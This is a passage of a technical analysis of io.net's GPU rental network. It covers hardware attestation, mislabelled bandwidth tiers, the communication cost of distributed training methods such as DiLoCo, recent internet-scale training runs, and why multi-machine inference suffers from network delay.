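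This test would have been more relevant because it resembles what renters do with the devices, and the work might also be useful in itself. But there is no sign that io.net ever deployed it, and its August 2026 documentation still describes the nonce puzzle as the hourly check.

### Attestation on confidential machines

io.net does have a stronger check for one part of its range. Its confidential machines support attestation: cryptographic evidence, signed by keys built into a chip, of what hardware and firmware is running. Nvidia gives each supported GPU a unique identity during manufacture. The renter's software sends the GPU a fresh random number, which is also called a nonce but here only prevents someone from reusing an old answer. The GPU returns a signed report on its firmware. The software traces the signature back to Nvidia through a chain of four certificates and compares the firmware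 measurements with Nvidia's reference values. All of this takes about 30 seconds.

io.net runs the Proof-of-Work test on suppliers, so renters have to trust io.net. Renters can run attestation themselves, but they need to trust Nvidia instead. A slower card can't pass attestation by luck, and modified firmware would produce the wrong measurements. But attestation doesn't measure how fast the GPU is running or its uptime.

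Attestation is also unavailable for most kinds of hardware that io.net accepts. The company offers confidential machines only with GPUs from the H100 to the B200, so a renter can't use attestation to check someone's RTX 3060. These data-centre GPUs are probably not the ones that most need checking.

io.net lists several things that GPU attestation leaves unchecked: the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the operating systems of the host and of the virtual machine, the network separation between virtual machines, and the physical security of the data centre. A separate attestation from the Intel processor covers some of the software on the renter's virtual machine. Neither can stop the supplier from unplugging it.

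The company also offers attestation for some of the AI models it hosts. The machine signs each answer with a key tied to its attestation report, so a customer can tell whether the answer came from that machine. But io.net's sample program, as published in August 2026, checks only the random number and the signature. It leaves the most important step, verifying the GPU and CPU evidence, as a "TODO" for the developer. A customer who copied the program unchanged would accept an impostor's server if it sent back the right number and signed its answers with its own key.

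## What network speed and delay allow: training versus inference

Internet providers quote speeds in megabits per second (Mb/s), while computers usually show file sizes in megabytes. A byte is eight bits, so anyone who mixes up the units is off by a factor of eight. io.net has probably done this on its order form for Ray clusters. The form offers four connectivity tiers, and *Deploy Ray Cluster* gives them in megabytes per second (MB/s):

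| Tier | Download / upload, as printed | The same speeds in megabits |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra High Speed | 1,600 / 1,200 MB/s | 12,800 / 9,600 Mb/s |
| High Speed | 800 / 600 MB/s | 6,400 / 4,800 Mb/s |
| Medium | 400 / 300 MB/s | 3,200 / 2,400 Mb/s |
| Low Speed | 100 / 10 MB/s | 800 / 80 Mb/s |

Elsewhere io.net uses megabits. *Device Object* gives each device's measured speeds in Mb/s. In August 2026 the company asked suppliers for at least 100 Mb/s down and 75 Mb/s up, and recommended 500 down, 250 up and a ping below 30 milliseconds for a better chance of being hired. *Connectivity Displays Incorrectly* tells suppliers who doubt their tier to run speedtest-cli, which reports megabits by default.

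The speeds on the form are most likely meant to be in megabits too. If they were in megabytes, a supplier with the recommended 500 Mb/s download speed (62.5 MB/s) would be too slow for even the lowest tier. In megabits, the same supplier narrowly misses Medium because of the upload speed. But the form still used megabytes in May 2026, so the calculations below cover both units.

This kind of speed test also uses a nearby server, so the connection between a device in Berlin and one in Singapore may be much slower than either device's test result.

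### Links inside and between servers

The interconnect is the link over which GPUs exchange data. Inside a server it may be PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, or NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between GPUs. Between servers, AI data centres often use InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

A full-width PCIe 5.0 slot carries about 64 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way. NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way on an H100 and 900 GB/s on a B200. Nvidia advertises twice these NVLink figures because it adds both directions. A 400-gigabit InfiniBand port carries 50 GB/s. An upload in io.net's High Speed tier runs at 0.6 GB/s if io.net means megabytes, or 0.075 GB/s if it means megabits. InfiniBand is therefore either about 80 or nearly 700 times as fast.

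On its marketing page *What network speeds does io.net provide?*, the company promises at least 10 Gb/s for every GPU and 100 Gb/s over InfiniBand for H100 clusters. This may be true of GPUs in data centres, but it can't be true of every device if suppliers need only 75 Mb/s of upload. The page also divides NVLink's 900 GB/s by eight, as if the figure were in bits, and so overstates the time for a 100 GB transfer by a factor of eight.

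### A training step on eight machines

Suppose a renter wants to train a model with 1 billion parameters on eight machines, each with one GPU. In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine has a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. Each machine calculates a gradient, a set of numbers showing how to change each parameter. The machines must then average their gradients through an all-reduce before starting the next step.

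At 16 bits per number, the gradients take up 2 GB. A common way to combine them is a ring all-reduce:

1. The machines form a ring, and each divides its gradients into eight parts of 250 MB.
2. In seven rounds, each machine passes one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Every machine then holds the finished total for one part.
3. In another seven rounds, the machines pass the finished totals around the ring until all of them have everything.

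With *N* machines, each one therefore sends

*2(N − 1)/N × 2 GB = 3.5 GB*

for *N* = 8. The computing takes much less time. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so a step of 1 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. If each GPU manages 400 teraflops (400 trillion operations a second), eight of them finish in about 1.9 seconds.

| Link | Time to send 3.5 GB | Share of time spent computing |
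|---|---|---|
| Low Speed upload, 10 Mb/s | 47 minutes | under 0.1% |
| High Speed upload, 600 Mb/s | 47 seconds | 4% |
| High Speed upload, 600 MB/s | 6 seconds | 24% |
| InfiniBand, 400 gigabits per second | 0.07 seconds | 96% |

Training software can start sending some gradients while it calculates the rest, but that saves at most 1.9 of the 47 seconds. Slower GPUs would also be busy for a larger share of the time, but only because the same work would take them longer. At a sixth of the speed, they would be busy 19% of the time.

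Fourteen rounds with 15 milliseconds of delay each add about 0.2 seconds, so a closer supplier with the same upload speed would barely speed up training.

The slowest device limits the speed of the whole ring, because all the data has to pass through every machine. If seven devices can upload at 600 Mb/s and the eighth has the supplier minimum of 75 Mb/s, each all-reduce takes over six minutes and the other seven wait. The form's single choice of tier should prevent the worst mismatches, but a device's available bandwidth can still fall when others in the supplier's household use the connection.

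### Synchronising less often

The obvious remedy is to exchange data less often. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, is the origin of most current methods for doing this, although the idea of training separately between exchanges is older. Each machine starts from the same model and trains alone for many "inner" steps, perhaps 500. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. With *M* machines, the average difference is

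*Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)*

where *θ_m* is the model on machine *m*. An "outer" optimiser treats *Δ* as a gradient and updates the old model, and all the machines continue from the result.

In the example, 500 steps take about 16 minutes of computing, followed by one 47-second exchange at 600 Mb/s. That reduces the overhead to about 5%. At 10 Mb/s the exchange still takes 47 minutes, so even DiLoCo would leave the GPUs idle three-quarters of the time.

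Training achieves somewhat less with the same amount of computing because the machines' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one machine to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By that estimate, the eight GPUs in the example would be busy 95% of the time but do the useful work of about five.

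DiLoCo does nothing about slow GPUs either. If one of the eight runs at half speed, it needs 31 minutes for its 500 steps, and the others wait 15 minutes for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) addresses this by letting each group of machines train at its own pace. A central program collects updates from a minimum number of groups, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and leaves out any that are late. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If io.net's tiers are in megabits, even the top one is slower, at 1.6 gigabits per second down and 1.2 up.

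### How large have internet training runs become?

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It describes the run as the largest of its kind, although *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already reported training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit network. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join the Covenant-72B run, and up to 20 participants contributed to each update, over connections limited to 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up.

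Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to synchronise, so they spent about 94.5% of the time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was 82%. Much of the improvement came from compression, as each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds.

The model was also reasonably good for its size. It scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. In the same comparison, a checkpoint of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, another model trained over the internet, scored 24%, about the same as random guessing.

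But Covenant-72B shows little about connecting gaming PCs, because each participant was a powerful multi-GPU machine and only the traffic between participants went over the internet.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run much closer to io.net's original idea. The researchers' company, Pluralis, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days in May and June 2026 with help from 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. About 60 took part at a time. Each needed a download speed of at least 200 Mb/s and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

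Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, so no machine had to hold all of it. The data passed between stages would normally be 671 megabits per batch item, which takes over three seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. The company redesigned the model to shrink this about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines working on the same stage averaged a random 5% of their parameters with each other while they continued training.

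The system trained 63% as efficiently as a cluster of H100s, measured in tokens per unit of available computing power. (This isn't comparable with Covenant's 94.5%, which only measures time.) The model learned nearly as well as a version trained on a conventional cluster, but that version used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression itself affected learning.

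The outside machines also had more memory than a typical home computer. Pluralis required 80 GB of RAM, and the median machine had 504 GB, which suggests that many were servers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, along with part of each remaining stage.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time. It expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than finding enough GPUs. Based on volunteer computing projects and Bitcoin, it thinks these networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it does not expect them to catch up with the leading AI companies this decade.

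### Could an io.net cluster do the same?

There is no sign that any of these runs used io.net. Covenant-72B relied on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants for AI work, and Pluralis used its own software.

io.net's documentation doesn't describe a low-communication method for its Ray clusters. A renter could install one, since Ray runs whatever Python program it receives, and an open-source version of DiLoCo exists. But Pluralis had to replace machines all the time. It counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, whereas an io.net Ray cluster, which could not take in new devices, would only have shrunk.

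However, io.net's order form listed PyTorch FSDP as an upcoming base image. FSDP splits a model's parameters across several GPUs and gathers them again for each layer, which takes more communication than an ordinary all-reduce. Covenant's participants also used FSDP, but only among the GPUs inside their own machines.

### Delay and inference

Inference, which means running a trained model, moves much less data than training but is more sensitive to delay. A language model writes one token at a time and normally needs each token before it can start the next. If a message between two machines takes 15 milliseconds, half of the 30-millisecond round trip that io.net recommends to suppliers, each token that has to wait for one such message is delayed by 15 milliseconds.

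If one machine holds the whole model, the request travels there once and the answer streams back. The network delay is added only about once per request, and 30 milliseconds is too short to notice.

If a model is too large for one machine, four machines could each hold a quarter of its layers. Each token then requires three transfers down the chain and one back to the first machine, which take 60 milliseconds in total. A 500-token answer therefore involves 30 seconds of network delay, however fast the GPUs are. If the machines are on both sides of the Atlantic, where io.net's marketing page gives a round trip of 80 milliseconds, the delay could exceed a minute. The chain can process several users' requests at once to keep the GPUs busy, but this doesn't shorten each user's wait.

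More bandwidth wouldn't speed up token-by-token generation much, because each message between machines is only about 8 kilobytes in a typical model with 4,096 numbers per token. Bandwidth becomes a problem with long prompts, because the chain of machines processes all their tokens together. A prompt of 2,000 tokens produces 16 MB of data at each step of the chain, which takes about half a second to send at 250 Mb/s.

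Splitting every layer across machines, as many inference programs do across the GPUs inside a server, is far slower. The GPUs must combine their results twice per layer, so a model with 32 layers needs 64 exchanges per token. At 15 milliseconds each, these take about 1 second, and the 500-token answer would take eight minutes. Over NVLink, the same exchanges take about a millisecond per token.

io.net's container service avoids the problem with a simple rule. In the May 2026 version of *Deploy a Container*, the company requires each container to run within a single node, meaning one physical machine, and does not support GPUs spread over several. In the September 2025 version of *Deploy a Container*, every container had to use exactly eight GPUs. By May the minimum was one, with officially no maximum, although the number of GPUs in the machine sets one in practice. io.net doesn't explain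 the rule, but the arithmetic is a good enough reason for it.

Even large models can fit on a single machine. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a 24 GB gaming card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, which fits on a server with eight H100s and 640 GB of GPU memory.

If one machine can't serve all of a renter's users, the renter can order extra copies. According to *Deploy Containers*, io.net's guide to the service, the order page has a field for these "replicas" on hardware that supports them. The copies don't need to communicate, so eight machines can answer up to eight times as many requests as one, even if they are on different continents. io.net also offers ready-made set-ups for particular models, with a suitable type and number of GPUs already selected.

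### Other jobs for slow connections

Batch inference, in which a model processes a large set of documents, is an even better fit. A million documents of 4 KB each total 4 GB, which takes about a minute to download at 500 Mb/s but may take a GPU hours to process.

Hyperparameter search also works well. The renter trains the same small model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, to find which work best. Each machine does one complete training run and sends back a score. It needs its own copy of the training data but downloads it only once, which takes 27 minutes for 100 GB at 500 Mb/s.

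Some forms of reinforcement learning fall in between. The model writes many attempted solutions, a program scores them, and the trainer updates the model to favour the better ones. Most of the work is writing the attempts, which separate machines can do. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect, a company that specialises in decentralised training, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines writing the solutions used about four times as much computing as those training the model. Sending a new 64 GB version of the model to the machines writing solutions takes 17 minutes at 500 Mb/s, so in this kind of training they often use a version that is a few updates old.

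### Performance on io.net's hardware

io.net does publish performance figures. On its marketing page it claims that eight GPUs joined by NVLink reach 95 to 98% of the ideal speed-up, and that Ethernet gives 80 to 90%. It doesn't name the model or the batch size behind these percentages, and a different choice of either could change them completely.

io.net's most detailed example is training Llama 3 70B on eight A100s, with 98% GPU utilisation and 5 to 8 milliseconds per gradient exchange. These figures are very hard to believe. Ordinary training of a 70-billion-parameter model needs over 1,100 GB for parameters, gradients and optimiser data, but eight A100s have at most 640 GB. Exchanging the gradients would also take about 0.8 seconds over NVLink, a hundred times longer than io.net says. The figures might make sense for fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, but io.net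 doesn't mention doing this.

The page cites no independent test, names no customer, and gives no result for a Ray cluster with devices in different places, where the network matters most. A renter considering such a cluster should time a 2 GB all-reduce on a small one before paying for a large one.
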